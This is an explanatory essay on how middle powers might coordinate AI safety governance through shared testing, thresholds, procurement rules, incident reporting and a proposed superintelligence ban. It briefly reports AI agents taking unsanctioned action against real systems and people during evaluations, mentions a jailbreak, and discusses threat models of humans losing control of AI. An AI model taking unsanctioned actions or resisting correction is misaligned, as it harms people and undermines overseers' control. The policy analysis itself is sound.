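# Middle-power coalitions and international AI safety governance

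## What middle powers are and why they distrust the leading AI states

A middle power is a state with considerable economic or diplomatic influence that is not a great power, such as Canada or Australia. Companies in the United States and China build nearly all of the most capable AI models. Other countries also face the dangers of these models, such as help with making biological weapons or breaking into computer networks, but their governments mostly cannot inspect the models. During 2026, some politicians and researchers have argued that some of these governments should set AI safety standards together, and perhaps enforce them, without waiting for the United States and China to agree.

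### A disputed label

Patrick (2026), in *The Middle Power Moment*, traces the idea of middle powers to Giovanni Botero, a sixteenth-century Italian diplomat who described a class of states between the great and the small, strong enough to stand without help from others. Australian and Canadian diplomats revived the idea after the Second World War to claim a role for their countries in the United Nations. There is still no agreed threshold for being a middle power, or agreed list of which states qualify.

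Some analysts define middle powers by their means, such as population and GDP. Others define them by conduct, expecting a middle power to work on shared problems and build coalitions independently, as "nobody's deputy sheriff" in the phrase of Gareth Evans, a former Australian foreign minister. The two definitions cover different countries. Russia has the means, but Patrick thinks its conduct deprives it of the influence that goes with the role. He also concedes that a test of conduct is subjective and tends to flatter the governments that claim to pass it. Several obvious candidates do not want the title. India expects to become a great power, Brazil prefers "major" or "emerging" power, and France and the United Kingdom still hold permanent seats on the UN Security Council.

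Writers on AI define middle powers largely by where the models come from. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) defines an AI middle power as a jurisdiction that hosts no frontier developer but whose market, regional influence or rule-making gives it some say over how companies deploy their models and what they must show about them. The policy writer Anton Leicht had earlier applied the term to the most advanced economies outside the United States and China. The paper drops this wealth requirement because it excluded countries whose rules matter. Kenya and Nigeria are drafting some of the most demanding duties for AI providers, and Brazil and Chile are legislating ahead of several G7 members. Nine of the paper's twenty jurisdictions are outside the G20, including Singapore, Switzerland and Taiwan.

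A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability reached so far, and a frontier developer is a company that trains such models. "Highest capability" is hard to define in a statute, so lawmakers often set a threshold based on the number of arithmetic operations used in training. California's Senate Bill 53 of 2025 sets its threshold at 10^26 operations. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

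Schwab and colleagues use the Californian threshold of 10^26 operations, which settles two of the borderline cases, France and Canada. Mistral AI in France and Cohere in Canada both train and release general-purpose models, but outside estimates put both companies below the threshold as of 30 July 2026. Both countries therefore count as middle powers for now, though a single large enough training run could change either country's status.

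The United Kingdom is harder to classify. Google DeepMind, which develops Google's Gemini models, has its head office in London, so a test based on where a developer has its headquarters could, read literally, group Britain with the United States and China. Schwab and colleagues nevertheless list it as a middle power. The listing makes sense if ownership is what counts, because DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, a Californian company that presumably has the final say on what to train and release. Unlike France or Canada, Britain has a frontier laboratory on its own soil that Parliament could regulate, but Alphabet could move the work elsewhere. The label is meant to distinguish governments that can act while a model is acquiring its capabilities in training from those that can act only when it reaches their market, and Britain falls somewhere between the two.

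### Tests and commitments

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do, such as whether it can find flaws in software or whether it disobeys instructions when that helps it finish a task. Verification, by contrast, means checking whether a state or company is keeping a commitment, without taking its word for it. Several countries have set up public bodies to evaluate advanced models, usually called AI safety institutes or AI security institutes. According to Schwab and colleagues, the British institute reported in July 2026 that AI agents (models that act on their own over many steps) had taken unsanctioned action against real systems and people nineteen times in ten evaluation runs.

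A binding commitment, unlike a voluntary one, carries legal consequences for whoever breaks it, such as a fine or an order to withdraw a product. Breaking a voluntary commitment may still cause embarrassment. Most of what middle powers have written so far is voluntary. Schwab and colleagues found only 22 percent of the relevant provisions in binding law.

### Three kinds of distrust

The claim that middle powers distrust the leading powers may mean any of three things. A government may doubt that a leading power will keep its promises, doubt that it will regulate its own developers, or fear that it will use its dominance in AI against its partners. These concerns have different remedies. For example, verification helps against broken promises but does not help a country that suddenly loses access to a model.

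Most of the evidence that the United States may not keep its promises comes from outside AI. In January 2026, President Trump openly threatened Denmark, a NATO ally that the United States is bound by treaty to defend, over Greenland. In AI, the United States has more often refused to make promises than broken them. *Washington Could Defuse Europe's "Kill Switch" Fears* (Reiners, 2026) describes how Roberto Viola, the EU's most senior digital official, went to Washington to sign the EU into Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on AI supply chains. His first request was guaranteed access to American chips and models, but he came home without even an informal assurance.

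The Chinese case concerns rare earths, the metals used in magnets and electronics. In July 2025, according to Asia Times, a summit between the EU and China produced a tentative deal to lift the limits Beijing had put on rare earth exports in April. The Dutch government then took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in the Netherlands, and on 9 October China announced new export limits. Beijing could therefore say that the other side had moved first. Because the deal was tentative and collapsed after a provocation, it is weaker evidence of unreliability than a broken treaty would be, but it is still a reason to doubt a safety agreement that depends on Chinese goodwill.

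One event raised both of the other worries. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic, a Californian frontier developer, to cut off every foreign national from its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order also covered foreigners inside the United States, including the company's own staff, and the letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way round the model's safeguards, which the company considered minor. It had no reliable way to check users' nationality on the spot, so it switched the models off for everyone. Two weeks later, according to the South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026), the government let Anthropic supply some "trusted" American firms.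 Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the controls ended on 30 June and general access returned on 1 July.

Reiners points out that the administration used export controls because it had no other tool, and export controls govern who may have a technology, not whether it is safe. Anthropic said it would accept a government power to block unsafe releases if a transparent process set out in statute governed its use. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government also used informal pressure, asking OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. California's statute applies to American developers. At the federal level, though, the United States had declined to sign the Paris summit's declaration in 2025, and in 2026 it issued improvised orders and requests that foreign governments could not predict and had no say in.

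China does supervise its AI developers, but the purpose of that supervision is open to doubt. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) describes how DeepSeek and MiniMax, two of the country's best-known AI companies, had to complete a registration process to release models openly and license them overseas. On 16 October 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. The controls would restrict running certain models on servers abroad but leave foreigners free to use the same models online. This is a sensible way to keep technology in China, but it would do little to protect foreign users, because they could still use a dangerous model through an app.

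Middle powers also fear coercion, and the June order heightened this fear most. Europeans and Canadians began to talk of an American "kill switch". Reiners thinks the fear is overblown. He argues that the order was a hasty reaction to an alleged jailbreak, and that the White House could coerce its allies in ways that would hurt the US less than shutting down its most profitable companies. He is probably right about the motive, but a foreign hospital or ministry that relied on the models would still have lost access for nearly three weeks, and American firms were the first to regain access to one of them.

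American chip policy also gives middle powers reason for distrust, and it predates the present administration. The latest step came in November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exemption for buyers that have American headquarters. The rule took effect three days after the government filed it for public inspection. According to the official release, BIS (2026), the rule is meant to close loopholes through data centres in third countries, so its target is China, but it also burdens Brazil and Singapore.

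China's record of coercion is longer and has involved materials more than AI models. The EU's security research institute, EUISS (2026), reports that Beijing halted all exports of certain critical raw materials to Japan in early 2026 to punish Prime Minister Takaichi for saying that Japanese forces might intervene if China attacked Taiwan. China's export limits of October 2025 went further on paper. MERICS, a German research institute on China, interprets them as claiming jurisdiction over potentially any product in the world that contains Chinese rare earths. Lawfare notes that the Nexperia dispute caused a chip shortage that European carmakers could not work around until January 2026.

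Beijing has so far taken only preliminary steps toward restricting access to AI itself. In July 2026, officials talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about curbing foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026). The October proposal did not go that far, but a country that replaced American models with Chinese ones would still risk having a foreign government restrict its access.

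### What the public thinks

Opinion surveys mostly address the worry about regulation. Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) reports whom people in 25 countries trust to regulate AI effectively. A median of 53 percent trusted the European Union, compared with 37 percent for the United States and 27 percent for China. Distrust was 48 percent for the United States and 60 percent for China. In Japan, 7 percent trusted China.

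Trust varied widely around these medians. Around six in ten people or more in India, Israel, Kenya and Nigeria trusted the United States, while most European publics did not. In Mexico, Argentina and Brazil, about a third or fewer trusted the EU as a regulator. A coalition that included Brazil and India could not assume that people in those countries shared the European view.

Pew published those figures eight months before the June order, and general opinion of the United States has worsened since. Pew Research Center's *People in Many Countries Now View China More Positively Than the U.S* (2026), based on interviews between February and May 2026, found that people saw the United States more favourably than China in only six of 36 countries, including Japan and South Korea. Between 2023 and 2026, the share of Canadians with a favourable view of the United States fell from 57 to 33 percent,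 while the share with a favourable view of China rose from 14 to 44 percent. In Australia, the Lowy Institute's *Trust in China* (2026) found that 28 percent of people trust China to act responsibly, three points fewer than trust the United States.

None of this quite amounts to confidence in Chinese AI. The Next Web's *The world thinks China is winning the AI race* describes a poll by the consultancy Public First in which clear majorities in 11 of 15 countries thought China was ahead in AI but did not consider it the most trustworthy.

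### Carney's speech and the AI debate

Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, made the best-known statement of the middle-power case before the June order, at the World Economic Forum in Davos on 20 January 2026. In the transcript in the World Economic Forum's *Davos 2026* (2026), he describes a rupture in the world order in which great powers use tariffs, finance and supply chains as weapons. He borrowed an image from Václav Havel, the Czech dissident and later president, of a greengrocer who avoids trouble by putting up a sign with a communist slogan he doesn't believe. Carney said middle powers had done much the same by praising international rules that they knew the strong ignored. He wanted them to take the sign down and to judge allies and rivals by the same standard.

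Carney argued that a country negotiating alone with a hegemon does so from weakness, and that such countries end up competing to be the most accommodating. He also argued that sharing the cost of resilience is cheaper than each country paying for its own. He proposed "variable geometry", meaning a different coalition for each issue among whichever states have enough in common, rather than a standing bloc. His examples were a coalition for Ukraine, another to link the Pacific and European trade areas, and buyers' clubs for critical minerals. Such small-group agreements are known in the literature as "minilateral" or "plurilateral". Patrick expects them to become more common, and thinks their members need to be relevant to the problem, ready to commit, able to pay and respected in their own regions.

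Carney devoted one sentence to cooperation on AI, saying that Canada was working with like-minded democracies so as not to be "forced to choose between hegemons and hyper-scalers" (the giant cloud companies). His concern there was dependence on suppliers. He did not mention testing models or the risk that people might lose control of them.

Internationale Politik's *The Carney Doctrine Needs a Dose of Realism* (2026) rated Carney's speech the best account yet by a Western leader of how middle powers could cope, but called for more honesty and realism. In February, Franklin (2026) applied the idea to AI safety in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. He argued that the rift with Washington left European governments freer to talk to Beijing than they had been as loyal American allies, and that they could also impose mandatory rules on every model sold in their territory. If China accepted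 some common safeguards, he argued, safety-minded people in the United States would have more influence, and a later administration could join an existing arrangement. Franklin admits that much of this rests on hope.

Canada turned the doctrine into policy. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Canada's AI Playbook* describes how the government, whose comprehensive AI bill died in January 2025, now combines domestic computing capacity, laws against specific harms and issue-based coalitions. David Lametti, Canada's ambassador to the United Nations, says the country does not want to rely on U.S. cloud companies.

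Carney's worry about dependence and Franklin's about safety can lead to different coalitions, since a country that owns its data centres may still not know whether the models in them are dangerous. There are four competing views on what middle powers should do. The first is that they should build shared tests and standards now, before any wider treaty exists. The second is that they should form a coalition strong enough to compel a halt to the development of superintelligence, AI that exceeds human ability across nearly all strategically important tasks. The third is that they should put national capacity and resilience first, so that each country can withstand AI-driven shocks and sudden loss of access to AI, whatever the leading powers do. The fourth is that no arrangement will contain the most serious risks without the United States and China.

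## The case for building shared tests and standards now

Middle powers already have part of what a testing regime needs. Schwab and colleagues mapped twenty jurisdictions and found that eleven have a public body with a mandate to evaluate AI, although only the EU's AI Office has legal power to act on its findings. They think attaching consequences to such evaluations is the shortest route to binding rules, and that each country could do this before the world agrees on which AI capabilities to forbid.

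People who want to start now have roughly this sequence in mind. Countries pool their testers so they can run evaluations with comparable results. They agree on which results are too dangerous and put those thresholds into purchasing contracts and market rules. They share reports when a model causes harm, and perhaps one day they set up an international body. Different authors defend different steps, some of which are much better supported than others.

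### Kendall's speech

Liz Kendall, Britain's technology secretary, gave the view official backing on 28 April 2026 at RUSI, a London defence think tank. In *Rebuilding Britain for the new world* (Kendall, 2026), she said that the geopolitical settlement of the last forty years had ruptured and that Britain needed more control over AI. She said Britain would back its own companies and work more closely with other "so-called middle power nations", including on standards for deploying AI, rather than seek self-sufficiency. She also promised that Britain would publish best practice on evaluating models when the international network of AI security institutes, which it chairs, next met in July.

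Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026) names France, Germany and Canada among the intended partners. Kendall told reporters that many countries wanted to learn from Britain's AI Security Institute, which had just tested Anthropic's Mythos model and shown that it could exploit security weaknesses.

These terms are modest, since deployment standards govern what people do with a finished model and a best-practice guide is voluntary. Kendall insisted that none of this weakened Britain's relationship with the United States, and she called a pause in AI a "double betrayal" of British talent and interests. Her wish to make Britain an indispensable partner was at least as much about industry as about safety.

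The June order against Anthropic came six weeks later and made the idea easier to defend in London. In July, Chatham House's *What the UK government should do on AI and tech policy* (2026) argued that a strategy of closeness to the United States alone "looks less sensible with every passing day". By October, Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) was urging Britain to advance the cooperation that other middle powers increasingly thought they needed.

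### Why now, and why in small groups

The argument for speed is that others will set the standards if middle powers wait. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* uses Pax Silica, the American-led supply-chain alliance, as its example. Japan and South Korea signed early, and the EU followed in late June 2026 after initial opposition from France. All three signed despite growing suspicion of Washington. Middle powers still join American frameworks by default where they have not built their own.

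At the June G7 summit, AI company executives also proposed a common framework for setting standards, in which governments would share some oversight with the companies. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) recommends accepting the proposal, provided that governments and civil society join the process and someone can enforce the resulting standards.

Delay also makes rules more expensive to align. Schwab and colleagues cite Christoph's work on how companies respond when regulators leave the details of a rule open. The companies build compliance systems around their own reading of the rule, separately for each country, and these systems are expensive to merge. Regulators that follow others' lead see this as a small matter until they try to align their rules, and by then companies in each country have already paid for different systems.

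The argument for small groups predates the one about AI. Two days after Kendall spoke, William Hague, a former British foreign secretary, made it in *The Future of Multilateralism* (Hague, 2026), which recommends small-group agreements where a global treaty is out of reach. One of his examples is made-to-order DNA synthesis, which a terrorist could misuse. About a thousand companies offer it, and roughly two-thirds of them are in nine countries, so an agreement among those nine to screen orders would cover most of the trade.

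Hague's nine countries include the United States and China, and the example shows that a small group needs members like these. Without them, nine middle powers that agreed on AI tests would include many buyers and users of AI but hardly any of the companies whose models they wanted to test.

*Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions* (Liu, 2026) offers a different reason for keeping groups small. Liu, a researcher at Cambridge's Bennett School of Public Policy, thinks trust grows where each member supplies something the others lack. For example, French, Israeli, American and Swedish firms each specialise in a different part of the optical components for advanced AI chips. She also proposes "functional equivalence", under which countries keep different rules as long as the rules produce equally good security and accountability. She writes about supply chains,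 so she does not show that the same arrangement would work for safety tests. But functional equivalence would save a testing coalition the years it might otherwise spend trying to make its members' laws identical.

### From pooled expertise to common thresholds

Testing a frontier model takes specialists whom AI companies also want to hire, usually for more money. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that the British institute has nonetheless recruited top technical staff, and that ten other countries have set up similar bodies, often with British help. Few of them could cover every danger alone. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that they specialise, so that one institute might study the internal workings of models while another measures how much a model helps someone learn dangerous biology.

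Governments that pool their testing have to share what they find, including flaws that an attacker could use. Boeing and Airbus compete for orders but still exchange safety information, because neither gains much by keeping it secret. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), which AI scientists from several countries drew up, suggests that the same is true of some AI risk evaluations and risk-management standards. The comparison is less reassuring for cyber tests, since a description of how a model broke into a network may itself be valuable to an intelligence service. A coalition would probably have to share its methods widely and some of its results only among close allies.

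Testers also need access to the models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that the British institute cannot compel a company to provide one and depends on goodwill. Shared testing might make that goodwill easier to get, because a common procedure would save a developer from arranging access separately with eleven institutes and answering the same questions each time. The saved work would not, however, give companies a reason to prefer a shared test to no test at all.

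Comparable evaluations are hard to produce. Suppose the British and Japanese institutes both test whether a model can break into a company's network. If the British give it a week and specialist tools, and the Japanese give it an hour and no tools, nobody can tell whether a difference in the results comes from the model or from the test. The institutes would have to agree on the version of the model, which safeguards stay on, the time and tools allowed, and the scoring. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* describes how this could produce a standard almost as a by-product. The institutes would agree on the steps for testing a given danger, and each country would then write those steps into its own rules. Kendall's promised guide to best practice fits into this process.

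Existing rules are a poor starting point for shared tests. Schwab and colleagues found 136 provisions on evaluation in the twenty jurisdictions they studied, and 90 of these allow or require self-assessment, in which the company or agency tests its own system. Most provisions that call for safety testing name the test but don't specify a benchmark or what result would count as failure. Only two cover how much a model adds to what a person could already do, which is the most important question for biological weapons. Four, all from New South Wales and India, cover whether people can stop or override the system.

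Once evaluations are comparable, governments can try to agree on thresholds, the results that trigger measures such as a delay or extra safeguards. They already agree on much of what to test for. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* finds the same few severe dangers in the EU's AI Act, the framework of the Emirati company G42 and the testing requirements of the Shanghai AI Lab. The Bennett School (2026) reports a broader convergence, with forums as different as NATO and the African Union arriving at similar priorities without negotiating them. But those priorities include data protection, workforce adaptation and health, and governments that share them may still disagree about how much help a model can give with a pathogen before it crosses a threshold.

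Governments have set different legal thresholds for AI models even where they measure the same thing. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, though the developer may try to rebut this. South Korea sets its threshold at 10^26 and also requires that the model be state of the art and meet a severity test. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations is therefore presumed to pose systemic risk in the EU but falls below South Korea's threshold.

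These thresholds only determine which models deserve scrutiny. A coalition would also need thresholds for what a model can do, and Schwab and colleagues found none in the 127 prohibitions they examined. Four jurisdictions' provisions on loss of control differ too much for a single test to check compliance with all of them. Emirati ethics texts forbid AI to hurt or deceive people autonomously, New South Wales asks for kill switches and limits on self-replication, India wants human approval for critical actions, and the EU's code of practice requires developers not to proceed in some circumstances.

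Without agreeing on a common line, governments could recognise each other's certificates, audits and evaluations, as the non-profit Partnership on AI recommends. This would fit Liu's idea of equivalence. It would work only if a failure in one country counted as a failure in the others. Otherwise, a developer could take its model to whichever institute was easiest to satisfy.

### From thresholds to purchasing rules and incident reports

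A government that wants to enforce a threshold can start by applying it to its own purchases, which usually requires no new law. Japan has partly done this. Its 2026 guideline for buying generative AI uses check sheets that require tests before release and after any major update to the model. The guideline binds only companies that sell to the Japanese government, but it covers both foreign and domestic suppliers.

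RUSI's *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race*, a 2026 commentary by Broderick McDonald, Connor Attridge and Alexandra MacEachern, would extend this to joint purchasing. It proposes a partnership between Britain and Canada with shared procurement, standards and verification, and with joint testing to check whether products comply. Allies in Europe and Asia could join later. The two governments would have more bargaining power together, and their companies could sell into a larger market with a single certificate. The commentary's main aim is faster AI adoption in Britain and Canada, and it treats safety as a condition of public trust. This makes the plan easier to justify to a finance ministry than one whose only purpose is restraint.

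It also creates the plan's main weakness. A purchasing threshold works only if the buyer will go without a model that fails, which will be hard for a government that has promised hospitals and armed forces rapid access to AI. The coalition's market must also be valuable enough to a developer to justify the cost of passing. Schwab and colleagues cite a more hopeful view from Hodes, a practitioner, that developers' incentives change wherever several countries with sizeable economies ask for the same thing. Laws on what companies may sell could apply the same thresholds to private buyers, and might spread abroad through the Brussels effect.

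Purchasing and market rules have another limit, which adding members would not remove. They take effect only when a developer offers a model for sale, but the unsanctioned actions that the British institute reported in July 2026 happened while the models were still in testing.

Incident reports are meant to reveal problems that tests miss. A duty to report works only if it specifies who receives the report, what event triggers it, when it is due and what happens to a company that fails to report. Schwab and colleagues found 27 provisions that impose or recommend reporting of serious AI incidents, but only three state both a deadline and a consequence. Ten of the twenty jurisdictions have no reporting duty of their own.

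Cooperation would add most in detecting faults that recur across models and countries, because no country can do this alone. Every duty that Schwab and colleagues found requires one company or agency to report on its own product or conduct. If the same fault appeared in three models in five countries, no official would be responsible for noticing the pattern. Financial regulators already require firms to group incidents and look for a common cause, so the method exists. Incident sharing was on the agenda at the 2026 G7 summit, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*.

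Sharing incident reports could also let countries without enforcement powers benefit from the EU's. Schwab and colleagues describe a proposal by Iradukunda under which a country would keep a database of incidents, sort them by the categories in the EU's code of practice and pass them to the EU's AI Office. The Office can demand information from a developer, test the model itself and restrict its sale. Kenya, which has promised a reporting channel but not yet created one, could use the arrangement without first acquiring such powers. The drawback is that the EU would decide which incidents deserved attention. Coalition members would also have to use the same definitions and protect companies that report honestly. To protect such companies, India's guidelines separate reporting from punishment, and a coalition that included both India and the EU would have to reconcile their approaches.

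An international body is the most distant step. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* compares it to the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. If institutes had agreed on how to test for each danger, they would already have written much of the new body's manual. Its inspectors would still need permission to enter the sites where companies train frontier models, which are mostly in the United States and China. In *How the UK should push for safer AI*, Krasodomski (2026) thinks Britain can use its G20 presidency to lead on safeguards against loss of control, but only if both countries support this.

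Hague generally favours small-group agreements but sees no way to police one on AI. He argues that inspectors can count warheads but could not know whether a government was running an AI programme in breach of a treaty, so enforcement would be "virtually impossible". He prefers shared norms and sees the AI Security Institute's technical work as a partial substitute for the missing agreements. His view of enforcement is too categorical, because researchers are developing hardware and cryptographic methods to check how much computing a training run used without exposing the model. However, no instrument in the twenty jurisdictions requires anyone to use these methods, and a coalition that began today would have to manage without them for some time.

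### How practice might harden into obligation

The sequence depends on voluntary practices becoming obligations, a process Hodes calls "convergence through practice." Voluntary commitments lead to shared assessments, then to similar standards, and finally to market expectations that work much like regulation. A company that has passed the same test for five governments will find it awkward to refuse a sixth, and insurers or banks may start to ask for the result too.

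Guidance can influence companies even when it is formally voluntary. Japanese companies treat a ministry's guidance as an order, according to an expert whom Schwab and colleagues interviewed. Banks in the United Arab Emirates risk their licences if they ignore the central bank's formally voluntary guidance on AI. In Chile, the consumer agency recommended that companies be open about their use of AI. Industry resisted at first, but chatbots on Chilean shopping sites now identify themselves as AI.

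In all three countries, however, the official who gave the advice worked for a body with leverage over the companies, since a bank needs its licence and a Japanese supplier wants the next contract. An AI safety institute in London or Ottawa has no comparable leverage over a developer in California, which can stop cooperating without breaking any law. For convergence through practice to work on frontier developers, the institutes would have to give their results to a body that does have leverage, such as a purchasing ministry, a financial supervisor or the EU's AI Office. Few institutes have such a connection so far.

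Since 2023, Britain, Japan, Canada, Singapore and the EU have all tended to build testing capacity first and postpone obligations, which should also temper expectations. The British institute is three years old and still relies on consent. An expert on Canada whom Schwab and colleagues interviewed did not expect Ottawa to adopt general AI rules, and noted that the major frontier developers had not signed the country's voluntary code. In 2026, even the EU removed the European Commission's power to make a code of practice generally valid, on the ground that codes have limited legal effect. Voluntary practice may still become binding, but this record suggests that it will do so only if someone legislates or at least writes it into a contract.

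### The meeting in Ottawa

Some of the people who would have to build such a coalition discussed it at the British High Commission in Ottawa in June 2026, during the week of the G7 summit. BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails* reports that the event brought together leaders of AI policy organisations with ties to government. Under the Chatham House Rule, the outlet could report what people said but could name only one speaker, Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who oversees the International AI Safety Report. He told the group by video that countries such as Canada had a lot to lose if others used advanced AI unsafely or to dominate them economically.

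Speakers thought that middle powers could create a new authority over AI companies, separate from the United States and China. One advocate, who had just returned from California, said that people working on frontier models at several companies were very worried about the pace of development. According to the advocate, they did not consider the American government a reliable, good-faith actor and wanted middle powers to "step up to the plate". This account is secondhand and all its sources are anonymous, so it is weak evidence of opinion inside the companies. That same week, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind called instead for a coalition led by the United States, and Carney reportedly agreed that the Americans could lead one.

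The bluntest objection came from a policy adviser who complained that Carney's Davos speech had had little meaningful follow-up. If Carney called for a pause in developing AI capabilities, the adviser said, "nothing would happen". But the adviser added that Canada does not yet hold the right chips (presumably bargaining chips) to make such a demand, and that this is a reason to build a coalition that does.

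The reply concedes that Canada is weak now and assumes that a coalition would be stronger, without saying what its members would bargain with. Shared tests alone would not give them bargaining power. They could give Carney better evidence that a model was dangerous, but a developer that ignored his call for a pause could ignore the evidence too. A common purchasing rule would depend less on cooperation from outside the coalition. If Canada, Britain and Japan refused to buy any model that failed an agreed test, they could carry out that decision themselves, and the developer would lose their business even if it kept training.

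## The case for a coalition that compels a halt to superintelligence

Some people think that training unsafe models could itself end in disaster, so they consider a refusal to buy those models inadequate. Researchers at Conjecture and ControlAI, two AI safety organisations, want middle powers to go much further and jointly prevent anyone, including the United States and China, from building superintelligence. They set out their reasons in *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* (2025), which models how an unrestrained race would unfold, and drafted an agreement in a follow-up paper.

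### The race they expect

If AI systems took over the parts of AI research that now limit its speed, whoever had the best system would also improve fastest, so even a small lead would keep growing. The skill of each side's strongest AI at AI research would determine that side's progress in everything else of strategic value, including weapons. The leader could eventually gain a "decisive strategic advantage", a position so strong that no rival could resist it.

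The researchers conclude that the leading powers will probably race for that position unless an international agreement stops them. They see three ways the race could end. One power could win and dominate the world permanently. People could lose control of the AI and be unable to correct it or shut it down, in which case humanity would die out or never regain power. Or a power that is falling behind could start a major war by attacking the leader's AI programme while it still can.

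An attack is most likely, in their view, if progress is easy to predict or the leader fails to hide its programme, because the laggard can then see that it is about to lose. This makes an agreement harder to design, because inspections make programmes visible, which reassures rivals that have stopped but might provoke rivals that are still racing.

All of this assumes fast AI progress. The researchers offer no detailed forecast for what happens if AI levels off before it can automate research, though they still expect trouble. For instance, foreign companies might automate much of a middle power's economy and leave its government with less bargaining power, which a ban on superintelligence would do little to prevent.

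### The Vassal's Wager

No middle power can stop the race alone, according to the model. Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea could delay AI programmes by withholding supplies, but the leading powers would probably find replacements within a few years. A middle power with nuclear weapons could threaten to use them if another country's AI research went too far, but few would believe the threat, because the threshold for using them would be vague and the only punishment would be catastrophic. Middle powers would also struggle to compete. Brookings notes that even a coalition could not match the leading powers' spending, and that separate national projects worth a few billion dollars are unlikely to change the strategic balance.

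That leaves what the researchers call the Vassal's Wager, in which a middle power allies with one leading power and hopes its patron wins. For the wager to succeed, the patron must reach superintelligence first, keep control of it and avoid a war with its rival. It must then respect its ally's sovereignty when nobody could force it to. If, for illustration, each of these four conditions had an independent 70 percent chance of being met, the chance of meeting all four would be about 24 percent.

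Allying with a patron in the race to superintelligence looks bad for a middle power, but so does staying neutral, because a neutral country would suffer from the same war or loss of control. Such an alliance is reckless only compared with a plan that would actually prevent the race, so the argument for the coalition depends heavily on whether it would work.

Forethought, a research organisation, proposes a more careful version of the wager. It advises middle powers not to build frontier models themselves, but to secure access to other countries' models, build up industries that powerful AI will need, such as robots and semiconductors, and keep any ability they have to retaliate with nuclear weapons. They could then use this leverage to ensure that superintelligence, once it exists, refuses to overpower them.

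Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy considers a similar safeguard in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence). The United States could write into its models' specifications that they must not help it overthrow foreign governments, although he suspects it would be reluctant to accept this limit. Such a rule would make domination less likely if outsiders could check that the models followed it, but it would not help if the patron lost control of its AI or went to war.

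### What the agreement would require

The follow-up paper by the Conjecture and ControlAI researchers deals mainly with how other states could push countries into a ban on superintelligence when neither the United States nor China has joined. For the ban itself and the checks on it, the researchers suggest joining their agreement to a separate "verification framework", such as Articles IV to IX of *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, wrote that draft for a treaty led by the United States and China.

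Article I of MIRI's draft would bar parties from developing or deploying superintelligence, or trying to, and require them to prevent such work in their territory. It would also bar them from activities that bring superintelligence materially closer, because nobody knows which advance would be the last one needed. Parties could continue some AI work that stays far short of superintelligence, under international supervision. Only they could do this work, or own chips that might lead to superintelligence if unsupervised. They would also have to help, or at least not obstruct, reasonable measures to stop outsiders.

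Members would have to check one another as well as outsiders. Andrea Miotti, the head of ControlAI, thinks they could, because advanced AI needs so much industrial infrastructure. Miotti (2026) notes in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* that the largest data centres use as much power as small cities and are visible from space. The Federation of American Scientists used free satellite images to follow the construction of one in the United Arab Emirates. Such images can show a building but not what its chips are computing, so members would still need inspectors or technical access. Miotti also expects better algorithms and smaller chips to make advanced AI projects harder to spot, perhaps within a few years.

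Members would also impose comprehensive controls on exports of AI hardware and software, and restrict imports of AI services from non-members. The researchers cite the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as precedents. But many companies and ministries in middle powers pay to use American models every day, whereas few countries depended on imported nerve gas. Strict import rules would cut these users off from most of the best models until the United States joined. That would go much further than the June order against Anthropic, and this time the users' own governments would be responsible.

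Members would agree in advance on red lines in AI research and attach a countermeasure to each, with penalties rising as the danger grew. A country that kept crossing them outside the verification framework would face tighter export controls, then targeted sanctions, broad embargoes and finally complete economic isolation. All members would act together, so outsiders would know what to expect and would have to spread any retaliation across the whole coalition.

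The coalition would use force only as a last resort. It would treat the most dangerous AI research as an imminent threat equivalent to an armed attack, and members could claim a right to self-defence in extreme cases. This would stretch international law a long way, because the UN Charter recognises self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and lawyers have long disputed how much earlier a threatened state may act. A treaty also binds only the states that join it, so the United States and China could reject the coalition's definition, and either could veto a Security Council resolution endorsing it.

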